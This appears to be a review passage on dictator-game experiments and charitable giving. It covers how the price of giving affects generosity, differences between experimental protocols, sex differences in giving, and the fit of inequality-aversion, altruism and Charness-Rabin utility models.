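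The theory would also do more than relabel past choices if the fitted functions predicted new ones. Andreoni and Miller weighted their six utility functions by the number of people each described and compared the predictions with results from other laboratories. At a price of 1, the functions imply an average gift of about 21 percent, and the dictators of Forsythe and colleagues gave 22 to 23 percent. The match is encouraging, but the test was easy, since the 176 subjects had already made decisions at that price and given about the same. A harder test would fit a function to some of a person's choices and predict the rest. For three students with clear patterns, Fisman and colleagues used each student's 50 choices to work out which points on a new budget she could pick without contradicting those choices. The range was often narrow, but they did not then offer the students those budgets.

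Andreoni and Miller left two double-blind studies, in which dictators gave 9.2 and 15 percent, out of the comparison because they thought the procedure changed the situation too much. They expected preferences to shift with features such as anonymity, the wording of the task or the other person's sex, and hoped later research would show that the shifts were systematic. Until someone specifies those shifts in advance, the charge that the theory is empty has some merit, because almost any surprising result can be explained by saying that preferences changed with the situation. The evidence for stable preferences covers only each person's choices within one session, under one set of instructions.

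### The same choices for different reasons

Even a perfect fit would not show why anyone gives. Suppose a dictator always passes a quarter of her tokens without checking what they are worth. Her choices satisfy GARP, and a CES function with a = 0.75 and ρ = 0 fits them perfectly. The function describes someone who weighs the stranger's payoff against her own, but she never considered the stranger's payoff. The five students near ρ = 0 in the experiment of Fisman and colleagues may have weighed the payoffs carefully, or they may have followed a fixed rule like hers.

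Chen and colleagues found signs that some people choose by rules of thumb. About a quarter of the customers they studied kept choosing points near the middle of the line when the two prices were similar. Of those who did this with risky investments, 45 percent also did it when giving money to a stranger, compared with 20 percent of everyone else. The researchers think these customers probably applied one rule of thumb to two screens that looked alike, though they might instead prefer balance in both cases. A rule can still express concern for others, since following "make it equal" at every price requires attention to what the stranger gets.

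Sen's own distinction, between sympathy and commitment, concerns people who do think about the stranger. He called it sympathy when another person's situation directly affects one's own welfare, as when someone feels ill on learning that others are being tortured. He argued that helping out of sympathy is in a sense egoistic, because the helper is pleased by the other's pleasure and may help for that reason. He first defined commitment as choosing something that one believes will bring less personal welfare than an available alternative. He then widened the definition to include a choice that happens to be best for the chooser but that she would have made even if it were not.

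Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that sympathy and commitment differ in the reason for the choice, whatever the chooser expects to feel afterwards. A committed person may enjoy having helped, but she would have helped even if she had expected no enjoyment from it.

Two dictators could each pass 12 of 40 tokens when giving is cheap and make identical choices on every other budget, yet have different motives. One might enjoy picturing a stranger opening an envelope with $3.60 in it, while the other might think she ought to share a windfall but would rather have the money. They would have the same GARP score and the same CES parameters, and an experimenter couldn't tell them apart by adding more budgets. To distinguish their motives, the experimenter would have to change the satisfaction a dictator gets from her gift without changing the payoffs.

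Sen therefore accepts that committed giving can be rational. In *Why Exactly is Commitment Important for Rationality?*, Sen (2005) argues that people can have good reasons to pursue aims other than their own interest, however broadly one defines it. He objects to giving a person a single ordering that is supposed to describe her choices, her interests, her welfare and her view of what should be done, and wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". The objection comes from his 1977 essay, as quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006).

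The distinction affects how economists can use the fitted functions. The near-total-maximisers valued another dollar for the stranger at 74 cents of their own when both had the same amount. If they gave out of sympathy, the stranger's dollar makes them about as well off as 74 cents of their own would. If they gave out of commitment, the 74 cents predicts their choices but doesn't measure any benefit to them, and an economist who included it when judging a tax or subsidy would overstate their welfare.

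## Has the price effect held up in later experiments?

Later experiments confirm that a stranger gets more money when giving is cheap. The evidence is much less clear on whether dictators also give up a larger share of their own money, as Andreoni and Vesterlund's students did. One reason is that every student in that experiment was both a dictator and someone else's recipient. A student who expects a gift from a classmate, and knows that her own recipient is also giving money away, faces a different problem from a dictator whose recipient just waits in another room.

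### Three ways to run a dictator game

Grech, Nax and Soos (2022) distinguish three dictator-game designs in *Incentivization matters*. In the standard protocol, which Forsythe and colleagues used, half the subjects are dictators and the other half only receive. In the interactive protocol, which Andreoni and Miller introduced, every subject decides as a dictator, receives money from someone else's decision, and keeps the earnings from both. Under role uncertainty, everyone also decides as a dictator, but the experimenters carry out only half of the decisions, and the other subjects only receive.

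Role uncertainty should not change a rational player's choice, because her decision matters only if she turns out to be a dictator, and in that case she faces an ordinary dictator game. In the interactive protocol, however, her final payoff and her recipient's both depend on what other people choose.

Engel's meta-study did not record which protocol each experiment had used, so Grech and colleagues checked the instructions for the 445 treatments in its main regression. They counted 383 standard treatments, 31 interactive ones and 24 with role uncertainty, and could not classify the other seven. Interactive designs are therefore rare among dictator games, but much of the best-known evidence on the price of giving comes from them.

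### What an expected gift does to generosity

A dictator with the preferences that Andreoni and Miller estimated for their near-equalisers has $10, and the price of giving is 1. If the recipient has nothing and will get nothing from anyone else, the dictator gives $3.84.

Now suppose she plays an interactive game and expects everyone else to give away a quarter of their $10. She would then receive $2.50, and her recipient would have $7.50 before her gift arrives. With the same utility function, she would give about 18 cents. She cares about the stranger as much as before, but gives less because the stranger already has money.

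Grech and Nax (2020), in *Rational altruism?*, worked out what happens when everyone reasons like this. A simple version has two players who start with 1 unit of money each. The first gives away x, the second gives away y, and each unit given away is worth m to the person who gets it. Their final payoffs are

S = 1 − x + m·y for the first player, and

R = 1 − y + m·x for the second.

If the first player gives slightly more, S falls by that amount and R rises by m times as much. With the CES function, where a is the weight on her own payoff and ρ describes her tolerance for inequality, she gains from giving more when

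m·(1 − a)·R^(ρ−1) > a·S^(ρ−1).

Suppose that both players have the same preferences and make the same choice. Then S equals R, the two powers cancel, and the condition becomes

m > a/(1 − a).

If m is above this threshold, then whenever both players give the same amount, each would gain by giving a little more, so the only stable outcome is that both give everything. If m is below it, both give nothing. These outcomes are called symmetric Nash equilibria because both players make the same choice and neither can do better by changing only her own. The same argument works in a longer chain, where each person gives to one stranger and receives from another.

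The parameter ρ has dropped out. A player who hates inequality and a player who barely notices it switch at the same multiplier if they put the same weight on their own payoff, because equal gifts leave the payoffs equal already. (A strict equaliser is a special case. Any amount is stable for her as long as everyone else gives the same.)

Putting Andreoni and Miller's estimates into the formula shows how far the two protocols diverge:

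| Group | a | Gives everything when m exceeds | Sacrifice to a passive recipient as m rises from 1/3 to 3 | Sacrifice in the interactive equilibrium as m rises from 1/3 to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total-maximisers | 0.576 | 1.36 | 4% to 78% | 0% to 100% |
| Near-equalisers | 0.654 | 1.89 | 45% to 32% | 0% to 100% |
| Nearly selfish | 0.758 | 3.13 | 1% to 23% | 0% throughout |

As giving gets cheaper, the near-equalisers give up less when the recipient is passive, but in the interactive equilibrium they go from giving up nothing to giving up everything. The nearly selfish give nothing in any of Andreoni and Vesterlund's eight decisions, because none had a multiplier above 3.

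This could undermine the sorting of students into types. A player who followed the equilibrium with a value of a between one-half and two-thirds would keep everything at multipliers up to 1 and give everything at 2 and 3. Her form would look like a total-maximiser's, even if she cared a lot about equality. A player with a value of a above three-quarters would look purely selfish despite having some concern for the stranger. Of Andreoni and Miller's 176 subjects, 51 matched the selfish or total-maximising pattern exactly. The estimates of a in the table have the same weakness, because they come from interactive sessions but are calculated as if students ignored what they would receive.

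Most students do not seem to have reasoned this way, though. The other 125 chose something in between at least some of the time, which the equilibrium rules out for any preferences except strict equality. The equilibrium also requires each student to expect the others to share her preferences and reason as she does. Even identical students would not have ended up with exactly equal payoffs, because the decision that paid a student as a dictator could have a different price from the one that paid her as a recipient.

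### Does the share passed rise when recipients are passive?

Grech and Nax ran the two protocols side by side, recruiting 206 dictators online for each, according to Lehtinen's (2024) review, *An Outline of the Dictator Game*. Each dictator made 20 decisions about 1,000 tokens, with multipliers from 0.1 to 2, one of which counted.

In the interactive equilibrium, anyone who values her own payoff more than a stranger's should keep everything at every multiplier below 1. Interactive dictators kept everything in only 13.2 percent of their choices, compared with 22.5 percent under the standard protocol. Dictators gave everything away in about 4 percent of choices under each protocol. The average share they passed was 31.3 percent in the interactive protocol and 26.5 percent in the standard one. Grech and Nax concluded that the protocols produce different behaviour, but that full rationality does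 not explain the difference.

Accounts of the multiplier's effect are hard to reconcile. Lehtinen writes that the share passed fell as the multiplier rose, although recipients still got more money. Grech and colleagues, two of whom ran the experiment, write that interactive dictators responded more to the multiplier, passing more when giving was cheap and less when it was expensive. Their summary probably deserves more weight than a second-hand one, but the disagreement makes it worth looking for other evidence.

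One source is their re-analysis of Engel's data. The team first corrected 286 standard errors and ten averages, which changed surprisingly few of Engel's conclusions. In the corrected data, the share of the money that dictators gave rose by about 2 percentage points for each extra unit of the multiplier, a result significant only at the 10 percent level. When the team let the effect differ between protocols, it was about 9.4 points in the interactive treatments. In the other treatments it shrank to 1.1 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

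According to these estimates, interactive dictators give about 6 points less than standard ones at a multiplier of 1 and about 11 points more at a multiplier of 3. The two groups give the same share at a multiplier of about 1.7. Most of the link between the multiplier and the share given therefore came from the interactive studies.

With only 31 interactive treatments, several of them from the same few teams, the regression cannot fully separate the effect of the protocol from other differences between the teams' experiments. It also fits a straight line, while the theory predicts a jump. The average slope in the standard protocol can be near zero even if individuals respond to the price, because total-maximisers and equalisers respond in opposite directions and their responses can cancel out.

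Rigdon and Levine's experiment at the University of Michigan provides a cleaner comparison, although it was designed to study sex differences. Its baseline, with 62 students, copied Andreoni and Vesterlund's experiment, including the eight decisions. In the other version, only half the students made decisions. The experimenter then determined a second payment by drawing a ball from a bingo cage, numbered between zero and the number of tokens. The dictator received that many tokens, and a different student who had only been a recipient got the rest. The 57 dictators in this version knew that their second payment would depend on the draw, not on another student's generosity.

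Converting the published payoffs into the share of tokens passed gives the following:

| Price of giving | Baseline, men | Baseline, women | Baseline, all | Bingo, men | Bingo, women | Bingo, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 28% | 26% | 20% | 13% | 16% |
| 1/2 | 27% | 28% | 27% | 19% | 15% | 17% |
| 1 | 12% | 26% | 19% | 17% | 18% | 18% |
| 2 | 9% | 25% | 18% | 15% | 19% | 17% |
| 3 | 8% | 22% | 15% | 15% | 21% | 18% |

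In the interactive baseline, the students' average sacrifice rose from 15 to 26 percent as the price fell from 3 to one-third. When the recipients made no choices, the average stayed between 16 and 18 percent at every price. Grech and colleagues found the same contrast across studies, but here it appeared within one laboratory and with one set of decisions.

The bingo version differs slightly from a standard dictator game because both people also got money from the draw, which may be why giving was so low. The groups are also small, and a different 57 students might have shown a visible price effect. But together with the regression, the table suggests that when recipients are passive, the average dictator gives up about the same share of her money at any price. The stranger still gets about nine times as much per dollar of the dictator's money at a price of one-third as at a price of 3.

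The purely selfish model still fails, but these findings cast doubt on the claim that people, on average, are willing to sacrifice more when a sacrifice does more good.

Two replications of Andreoni and Miller's work that Lehtinen describes are consistent with this doubt. Pamela Jakiela had 144 Berkeley students divide money at the five prices from one-third to 3. Both members of each pair decided but only one decision counted, so the design used role uncertainty, not the interactive protocol. The students spent a larger share on the other person when giving was more expensive, as equalisers do. Xue and Ohtsubo repeated the experiment in Japan, once with 78 people and low stakes and once with 58 people and higher stakes. In each, more than 80 percent passed the GARP test of consistency. About 73 percent in the first and 50 percent in the second were closest to the equalisers, compared with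 30 percent of Andreoni and Miller's subjects. Consistency seems to carry over to new groups better than the mix of types does, and the mix determines whether the average sacrifice rises or falls with the price of giving.

### Do men and women still respond differently?

In Rigdon and Levine's baseline, women gave significantly more than men at prices of 1 and above, but in the bingo version none of the eight gaps between men and women was statistically significant. Rigdon and Levine inferred that men and women differ in what they expect others to give, not in their taste for fairness. In an interactive game, someone who expects her classmates to be stingy may give less herself.

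The idea is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the contrast between "significant" and "not significant" suggests. With 26 men and 31 women, the bingo version could easily have missed a real difference. The proper test is whether the gap between men and women changed from one version to the other. At prices of 1 and above, recipients got about $1.07 less from men than from women in the baseline and 20 cents less in the bingo version, and the difference between those gaps has a p-value of 0.10.

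The estimates in the bingo version also run opposite to what this explanation predicts. As in 2001, men gave up a larger share when giving was cheap than when it was expensive (20 percent against 15), and women gave up a smaller one (13 percent against 21). In the baseline, which was supposed to reproduce the 2001 result, the share women gave up barely changed with the price, and men never gave clearly more than women, even when giving was cheapest. Rigdon and Levine replicated women's greater generosity at high prices but not men's greater generosity at low prices.

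It is also unclear whether a higher expected payment makes people kinder. The bingo draw paid dictators half the tokens on average, far more than the roughly one-fifth that students passed in the baseline. Yet recipients got less in the bingo version, an average of $1.54 compared with $2.05 in the baseline. If expectations matter, the relevant one is probably how decently other people will behave, and a bingo draw is unrelated to that. The journal version of the study, *Gender, Expectations, and the Price of Giving* (2018), is more cautious and calls differences in expectations "part of the larger story".

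A direct measure of expectations does little to support the theory. In *Gender and Economic Norms*, Mayo (2017) described an online dictator game to 163 people and asked them to guess how much of $1 men or women had sent when the recipient got only a fifth of the amount sent. The best guess won $20.

| | Guess about men | Guess about women |
|---|---|---|
| Men guessing | 33 cents | 48 cents |
| Women guessing | 30 cents | 48 cents |
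| Actual amount sent | 20 cents | 28 cents |

Both sexes expected women to send more than men, and both overestimated how much each would send. But men and women held nearly the same beliefs, and both would expect about 40 cents from a giver whose sex they did not know, so different expectations could hardly make them give differently. The survey covers a single, very high price and a different group of people from the Michigan students, so it does not rule the theory out. Mayo prefers the explanation that each sex follows its own norm, with women tending to share and men tending to maximise the group's total. He tried to change people's choices by telling them what other men or women had done, but the results were inconclusive.

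Mayo's earlier experiment, from 2016, is more informative about the price effect. Dictators chose how much to send at multipliers from 0.2 to 5, and the recipients seem to have been passive. Women sent roughly the same amount at every multiplier, while men sent less than women when the multiplier was low and more when it was high. This reproduces the result for men in Andreoni and Vesterlund's 2001 experiment, including the crossing, without an interactive protocol. The women in the 2001 experiment gave up slightly less as giving got cheaper.

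Other studies differ on which sex is more sensitive to price. Mayo lists Cox and Deck (2006), who found women more sensitive, and Eckel and colleagues (2017), who found the opposite. He also misreads Andreoni and Vesterlund as evidence that women are more price-sensitive, when their data show the reverse. Rigdon and Levine note that Stephan Meier's field experiment with matched donations found no sex difference in price sensitivity.

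The protocol may account for some of this disagreement. Grech and colleagues report that in a representative sample of Americans, women were more generous in the interactive game and men in the standard one. If that holds up, the choice of protocol can determine which sex appears more generous. The same problem affects comparisons between social classes. A well-known study found Yale law students more selfish and more focused on the total payoff than ordinary Americans, but the Yale students played an interactive game and the other Americans a standard one. In a later experiment with both protocols, members of an American elite gave less than other people only in the interactive game, and only at multipliers below 2.

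The evidence on sex differences is much better at a price of 1, and the gap there is small. Bilén and colleagues estimate it at 2.3 points, using data on 15,016 people in 117 experimental conditions. They also estimate that the true gap varies between settings with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, which is larger than the average gap, so men could well be more generous than women in some settings. When the recipient was a charity, the gap was 10.9 points, or 8 points without one study that allowed only all-or-nothing giving. Michelle Rao's separate Bayesian meta-analysis puts the gap at 3.2 points, with a 95 percent probability that it lies between 1.7 and 4.5. Rao attributes most of the variation between studies to chance, which would leave less room for settings where the gap reverses.

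The laboratory test by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues found a surprisingly large gender gap in giving. Women gave 35 percent of their €10 and men gave 25 percent, and 92 percent of women gave something compared with 75 percent of men. The unadjusted 10-point gap in the share given is more than four times the meta-analytic estimate for anonymous recipients. If gaps vary as Bilén and colleagues estimate, only about one setting in a hundred would have a gap that large.

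The sample is so large that chance is an unlikely explanation. But all the subjects were students at one Spanish university, so the result may not hold for other populations. The researchers did not preregister their analysis until July 2023, when they already had data from 749 of the subjects. They also paid each subject for only one of the two roles, chosen at random, so a gift and a receipt could never both count for the same person. This makes the design closer to role uncertainty than to the interactive protocol of 2001.

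None of these large studies varied the price of giving. They show that women give somewhat more than men when each dollar given up provides one dollar to the recipient, which fits the right-hand part of Andreoni and Vesterlund's crossing curves. The evidence for the left-hand part, where giving is cheap and men give more, still comes from a few much smaller experiments.

### Matches, rebates and real donations

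Outside the laboratory, the price of giving falls when someone matches a donation or when the donor gets a partial rebate, such as a tax deduction. A match of s dollars per dollar donated lowers the price as much as a rebate of s/(1 + s) per dollar, so a one-for-one match is equivalent to a 50 percent rebate.

Suppose a donor is willing to give up $10 so that a charity gets $20. With the match, she writes a cheque for $10. With the rebate, she writes one for $20 and gets $10 back. If she cares only about how much money she and the charity end up with, she should choose the same outcome either way.

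A donor who writes the same $10 cheque whatever the offer produces a very different pattern:

| Match | Equivalent rebate | Price of giving | Charity gets from a $10 cheque with the match | Charity gets with the rebate | Cost to the donor with the match | Cost with the rebate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1.00 | $10 | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| 1 to 1 | 50% | $0.50 | $20 | $10 | $10 | $5 |
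| 2 to 1 | 67% | $0.33 | $30 | $10 | $10 | $3.33 |
| 3 to 1 | 75% | $0.25 | $40 | $10 | $10 | $2.50 |

An economist would estimate this donor's price elasticity as −1 from the matches alone and zero from the rebates alone, even though she pays no attention to the price.

In *Rebate Versus Matching*, Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman (2003) had subjects divide money between themselves and a charity under matches and rebates that set the same price of giving. Charities received significantly more under the matches. A utility function over the two final payoffs cannot explain this difference, because it treats the two subsidies as the same. Tax deductions work like rebates, so tax data and matching campaigns may give different estimates of price sensitivity even for the same donors.

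Dean Karlan and John List (2007) tested matches of different sizes in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* A US nonprofit sent letters to more than 50,000 previous donors. Some letters offered no match, and the others offered 1 to 1, 2 to 1 or 3 to 1. Offering a match raised the money donated per letter by 19 percent, not counting the match itself, and raised the share of people who donated by 22 percent. The larger matches had no more effect than the 1-to-1 match.

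This is often taken as evidence that donors ignore the price once there is any match, but the laboratory results look much the same. Andreoni and Vesterlund's students passed about 25 percent of their tokens at a price of 1 and about 32 percent at prices of both one-half and one-third. In both cases, the amount people give up rises by a fifth to a quarter when the price first falls and then levels off. The agreement could be a coincidence, since only about one letter in fifty brought a donation and the students were dividing money they had just received. Besides lowering the price, a match also shows that another donor thinks the charity is worth supporting.

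The pressure of the request can matter as much as its price. In *The Importance of Being Marginal*, DellaVigna, List and colleagues (2013) sent fundraisers door to door for two charities. When the visit came without warning, men and women gave about equally often. When a flyer the day before let households opt out by ticking a box, women gave significantly less often and men only slightly less. The researchers estimate that altruism varies less among women than among men, so more women are nearly indifferent between giving and not giving, and a small change in the request can alter their decision. This resembles the laboratory finding that more men are at the extremes. A sex difference in donations may therefore reflect how easy it was to say no.

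Donors who cared about the price of giving would also care about how much a charity achieves, because a charity that helps twice as many people per dollar halves the price of helping each person. *Meta-analyses on charitable giving clarify evidence for empathic and effective altruism* (Hornsey, Spence and Chapman, 2026) combines 416 results from 124 papers and nearly 75,000 people. Overall, giving had a correlation of 0.34 with effectiveness and 0.25 with empathy.

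The effectiveness result depends almost entirely on how the studies were done. When researchers measured how effective people thought a charity was, or how much effectiveness mattered to them, the correlation with giving was 0.42. When researchers varied the effectiveness and observed what people gave, the correlation was 0.03, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.10 to 0.17. The second kind of study is better evidence of cause and effect, because people who already like a charity may well judge it effective, which would produce a strong correlation even if effectiveness influenced no one's decision.

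We would expect a correlation near zero if donors gave the same amount of money at every price. This fits the flat average sacrifice in Rigdon and Levine's bingo version and the lack of any extra response to larger matches in Karlan and List's experiment. It counts against the idea that most donors are total-maximisers, who would give much more to a charity that achieved much more. It does not show that donors are indifferent to the people they help, because someone can care about recipients and still settle on a fixed sum.

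Chan and Feldman (2025), in *Factors impacting effective altruism*, found other departures from total-maximising in a replication with 1,403 Americans. Their subjects preferred charities that seemed to waste less and charities that helped people from their own group. They also preferred to spread donations over several charities, while a total-maximiser would normally give a small donation entirely to the charity where each dollar does the most good.

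Research on donations also has replication problems. UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate* describes a review of repeated experiments, which found that the preference for helping a single named victim over a statistical group did not replicate in field experiments or in a registered report. The review's researchers warn that meta-analyses of published studies probably overstate effects. That warning applies more to the strong correlation Hornsey and colleagues found in studies that measured effectiveness than to the weak one in the experiments, which could not shrink much.

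## How is altruism added to a player's payoff?

A purely selfish player's utility is her own payoff. Economists model a player who cares about others by including other people's payoffs in her utility, and still assume that she picks the option with the highest utility. The CES function that Andreoni and Miller fitted does this, but it can fit people who equalise payoffs, people who maximise the total, and most people in between, so a good fit is weak evidence about why anyone gives. Other models assume a particular motive, and each motive implies its own response to the price of giving.

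Suppose again that a dictator has $10 and passes x dollars, which are multiplied by m. The dictator's payoff is S = 10 − x and the recipient's is R = m × x.

### A fixed weight on the other person's money

The simplest altruistic utility function is

U = S + αR,

where α, the altruism weight, is how much she values a dollar of the recipient's relative to a dollar of her own. Passing a dollar changes her utility by αm − 1. The change is the same however much she has already passed, so if the first dollar is worth passing, so is the last. She gives everything if αm is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1.

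A dictator may therefore keep her money even when giving it away would increase the total payoff. At m = 3, the stranger receives $3 for each dollar she gives up, but a dictator with α = 0.3 values that $3 at only 90 cents, so she keeps her dollar. With α = 0.5, she gives nothing at m = 1/3 or m = 1 and all $10 at m = 3. To give anything at m = 1, she would have to value the stranger's money more than her own. A dictator with α = 1 maximises the total payoff.

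In Engel's data, about 58 percent of dictators gave something but not everything. A fixed weight allows this only if αm equals exactly 1.

### A weight that shrinks as the recipient gets richer

People may care more about a stranger's first dollar than about the stranger's hundredth. Logarithms capture this, because the logarithm of a payoff rises steeply when the payoff is small and slowly when it is large:

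U = ln S + α ln R.

The value of keeping one more dollar is now 1/S, and the value of passing one more is α/x. The multiplier has dropped out, because ln(m × x) equals ln m + ln x and she cannot change ln m. Setting the two values equal gives

x/10 = α/(1 + α).

A dictator with α = 1/3 therefore gives up 25 percent of her money at every price. The stranger gets 83 cents at m = 1/3, $2.50 at m = 1 and $7.50 at m = 3. α is how much of her own money another dollar for the stranger is worth to her when both have the same amount. That value doubles when the stranger has half as much as she does.

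This is the CES function with ρ = 0. It fits the flat average sacrifice in Rigdon and Levine's bingo version, although a mix of equalisers and total-maximisers could also produce that average. Under this formula the stranger's first cent is infinitely valuable, so anyone with an α above zero must give something, but 36 percent of Engel's dictators gave nothing.

### Disliking unequal payoffs

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people care about the gap between payoffs:

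U = S − γ × (R − S) if the recipient has more, and

U = S − β × (S − R) if the dictator has more.

The parameter γ, which Fehr and Schmidt write as α, measures how much a player minds each dollar by which she is behind, and β measures how much she minds each dollar by which she is ahead. They assume that β is no larger than γ and is less than 1. If β were above 1, she would burn a dollar of her own to be a dollar less ahead.

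While she is ahead, passing a dollar costs her $1 and narrows the gap by 1 + m dollars. This is worth doing if β(1 + m) is above 1, that is, if β exceeds 1/(1 + m). If so, she keeps passing money until the payoffs are equal. Then she stops, because another dollar would cost her money and also put her behind. The model sorts dictators into four groups:

| Value of β | Sacrifice at m = 1/3 | At m = 1 | At m = 3 |
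|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0% | 50% | 25% |
| Above 0.75 | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Only people with β above 0.75 equalise payoffs at all three prices. Someone with β between 0.25 and 0.5 keeps everything in an ordinary dictator game but gives up a quarter of her money when m = 3. Andreoni and Miller's nearly selfish group behaved much like this.

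Blanco, Engelmann and Normann, whose work Engelmann and Strobel summarise in their survey, measured β directly by asking 72 people to choose between £20 for themselves with nothing for the recipient and £x for each of them, for every whole number x from 0 to 20. Someone who switches to the equal split at £12 has a β of 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. Sixty-one of the 72 were consistent, meaning that if they took one equal split, they also took every larger one. Their switching points ranged from £0 to £20. But the same people also played other games, and 38 percent violated the assumption that being ahead bothers people no more than being behind.

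Like the fixed weight, the model has trouble with in-between gifts, because its formula is piecewise linear. At m = 1 a dictator gives nothing or exactly half, unless her β is exactly one-half. The linearity also makes the model fail for the students in Andreoni and Miller's last session who paid to make everyone poorer. It predicts that a student with 10 tokens facing a stranger with 130 would cut the value of a token to zero if her γ were above 1/12, but only one student ever cut it that far.

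Curved versions of the formula could fix both faults. The harder problem is that many people give even when it leaves them worse off than the recipient. In *Direct Tests of Individual Preferences for Efficiency and Equity*, Cox and Sadiraj (2010) gave both members of each pair $10, plus a $5 show-up fee, and let one of them pass money to the other, with each dollar passed becoming $3 (m = 3). The payoffs were already equal, so anyone who dislikes inequality should have passed nothing, whatever the exact formula. Subjects collected their money from numbered mailboxes that the experimenters could not connect to a person. Nineteen of the 30 dictators gave something. The average gift of $3.60 left the average dictator with $11.40 and the average recipient with $25.80. One typical explanation was "It only cost me $1 to give $3 to the other guy."

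The eleven dictators who gave nothing could have been selfish, so inequality aversion was not needed to explain anyone's choice. Thirty people is a small sample, but a gap between 63 percent and zero is too large to be due to chance. Cox and Sadiraj also compare their $3.60 with the roughly $1 that dictators gave at m = 1 in the double-blind games of Hoffman and colleagues, and report a price elasticity of −1.12. That figure seems to be based on dollars sent. The same formula gives about −1.65 with dollars received, which Andreoni and Vesterlund use in their calculation. Both figures are rough because the recipients in Hoffman and colleagues' games started with nothing.

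### Caring about one's share of the total

Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels published a rival theory of inequality aversion in 2000. In their version, a person cares about her own payoff and about her share of all the money paid out, and for any given payoff she likes an equal share best. They leave the exact function open. A simple example for two people is

U = S − k × (S/(S + R) − 1/2)²,

where k measures how much she minds an unequal share.

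At m = 1 the total is always $10, and the player's best gift is 1/2 − 5/k of the endowment, or 25 percent when k = 20. With the same k, she gives about 16 percent at m = 3, where a smaller gift brings her share closer to one-half. She gives nothing at m = 1/3, because each dollar she gives up changes her share too little to make up for the lost dollar.

Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's formula, Bolton and Ockenfels's can produce gifts between nothing and an even split, but it cannot produce an even split at m = 1. When a dictator's share is close to one-half, a slightly larger share hardly bothers her, while an extra dollar is still worth just as much to her, so she always keeps a little more than half. In fact, about one dictator in six gives exactly half. Engelmann and Strobel point out that Bolton and Ockenfels could avoid this problem only by allowing some people not to want more money, which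 contradicts another of their assumptions.

The theory also implies that a person doesn't care how the rest of the money is divided among other people. Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, tested this with 24 people who each chose between two divisions among three players. One gave everyone 575 units of laboratory money. The other gave the chooser 600 and the other two players 900 and 300. The chooser's share of the total is one-third either way, so the theory predicts that she will take the extra 25 units, but 54 percent chose 575 for everyone.

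### Total payoff and the worst-off person

Charness and Rabin proposed that people want to raise the total and are especially keen to help whoever has least:

U = (1 − λ) × S + λ × [δ × (the smaller payoff) + (1 − δ) × (S + R)].

The parameter λ is the weight a player puts on the common good as opposed to her own money. Within the common good, δ is the weight on the worst-off person's payoff, and 1 − δ is the weight on the total payoff of all players.

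While she has more than the recipient, a gift raises the smaller payoff, and she gives if λ(m + δ) is above 1. Once the payoffs are equal, any further gift lowers the smaller payoff, which is now hers, so she continues only if λ(1 − δ)m is above 1. With λ = 0.8 and δ = 0.5, she gives nothing at m = 1/3, half at m = 1 and everything at m = 3. A person with Fehr and Schmidt's preferences and β = 0.6 also gives nothing at m = 1/3 and half at m = 1, but gives only 25 percent at m = 3.

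Charness and Rabin ran 29 short games with 467 people in Barcelona and Berkeley to see which motive is stronger. In the simplest, one person chose between two divisions of money and the other had no say. A hundred units were worth $1 at Berkeley and about 70 cents in Barcelona.

| Place | Option A (chooser / other) | Option B (chooser / other) | Chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | 400 / 400 | 400 / 750 | 69% |
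| Barcelona | 400 / 400 | 375 / 750 | 48% |
| Berkeley | 400 / 400 | 375 / 750 | 50% |
| Barcelona | 600 / 300 | 500 / 700 | 33% |
| Berkeley | 700 / 200 | 600 / 600 | 73% |
| Berkeley | 800 / 0 | 400 / 400 | 22% |
| Berkeley | 200 / 800 | 0 / 0 | 0% |

About half of the people paid 25 units to give someone else 350, although this put them far behind. Inequality aversion can't explain that choice. It also predicts that anyone with γ above one-third would prefer 0 and 0 to 200 and 800, but none of the 36 people who faced that choice picked 0 and 0. The best evidence for inequality aversion is that 31 percent chose 400 each when they could have given the other person 750 at no cost to themselves, though some of them may have wanted to end up ahead rather than equal.

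The games are also evidence against a fixed altruism weight. In one game, players chose between 600 for themselves with 300 for the other person, and 500 with 700. In another, they chose between 700 with 200, and 600 with 600. In both, giving up 100 units gave the other person 400 more, so a fixed weight predicts the same choice. Yet 73 percent gave when the gift produced equality, and only 33 percent when it left them with less than the other person. The two games were run in different cities, which weakens the comparison, although choices were almost identical in the one game run in both cities.

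Charness and Rabin then estimated the weight that people put on the other person's money, using 903 decisions, including some in games where the other player had moved first. A single fixed weight came to 0.212, leaving 0.788 on the chooser's own money, which makes α about 0.27. When they let the weight depend on who had more, it was 0.42 for choosers who were ahead and almost exactly zero for those who were behind. The typical chooser who was ahead valued the other person's dollar at about 73 cents of her own. The second version fitted far better. It also predicts that a dictator gives nothing at m = 1, where giving would require a weight above 0.5, and equalises payoffs at m = 3. One set of parameters for everyone can't reproduce the mixture of people who keep everything and people who split evenly.

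The near-zero weight on people who are ahead is awkward for both theories, as Charness and Rabin acknowledge. Fehr and Schmidt's model requires a negative weight, and Charness and Rabin's requires a positive one. A model in which people help those who have less and ignore those who have more fits the data about equally well.

Charness and Rabin also found that 97 percent of the 232 choices in the simple dictator games were consistent with their theory, compared with 75 percent for inequality aversion and 68 percent for selfishness. Part of this lead arises because their theory ruled out one of the two options in only 62 of the 232 decisions. It was right in 87 percent of those 62. Inequality aversion made a definite prediction in 106 decisions and was right in 46 percent of them, slightly worse than chance.

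### Efficiency against equality

A game with three people makes the motives easier to separate, because the dictator can redistribute money between two others without paying for it. Engelmann and Strobel, in *Inequality Aversion, Efficiency, and Maximin Preferences in Simple Distribution Experiments* (2004), gave the dictator a fixed middle income and asked her to choose among three ways of dividing money between a richer and a poorer person. Fehr and Schmidt's theory predicts that she helps the poorer person, because this narrows the gap between her income and each of theirs. Bolton and Ockenfels's theory predicts that she helps the richer one, because of how the options change her share of the total.

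Fehr and Schmidt's theory did better, but apparently because its predictions happened to match those of maximin preferences, the wish to help the worst-off person. A mixture of selfishness, maximin preferences and concern for the total payoff explained most of the choices. Some important patterns fit neither theory of inequality aversion.

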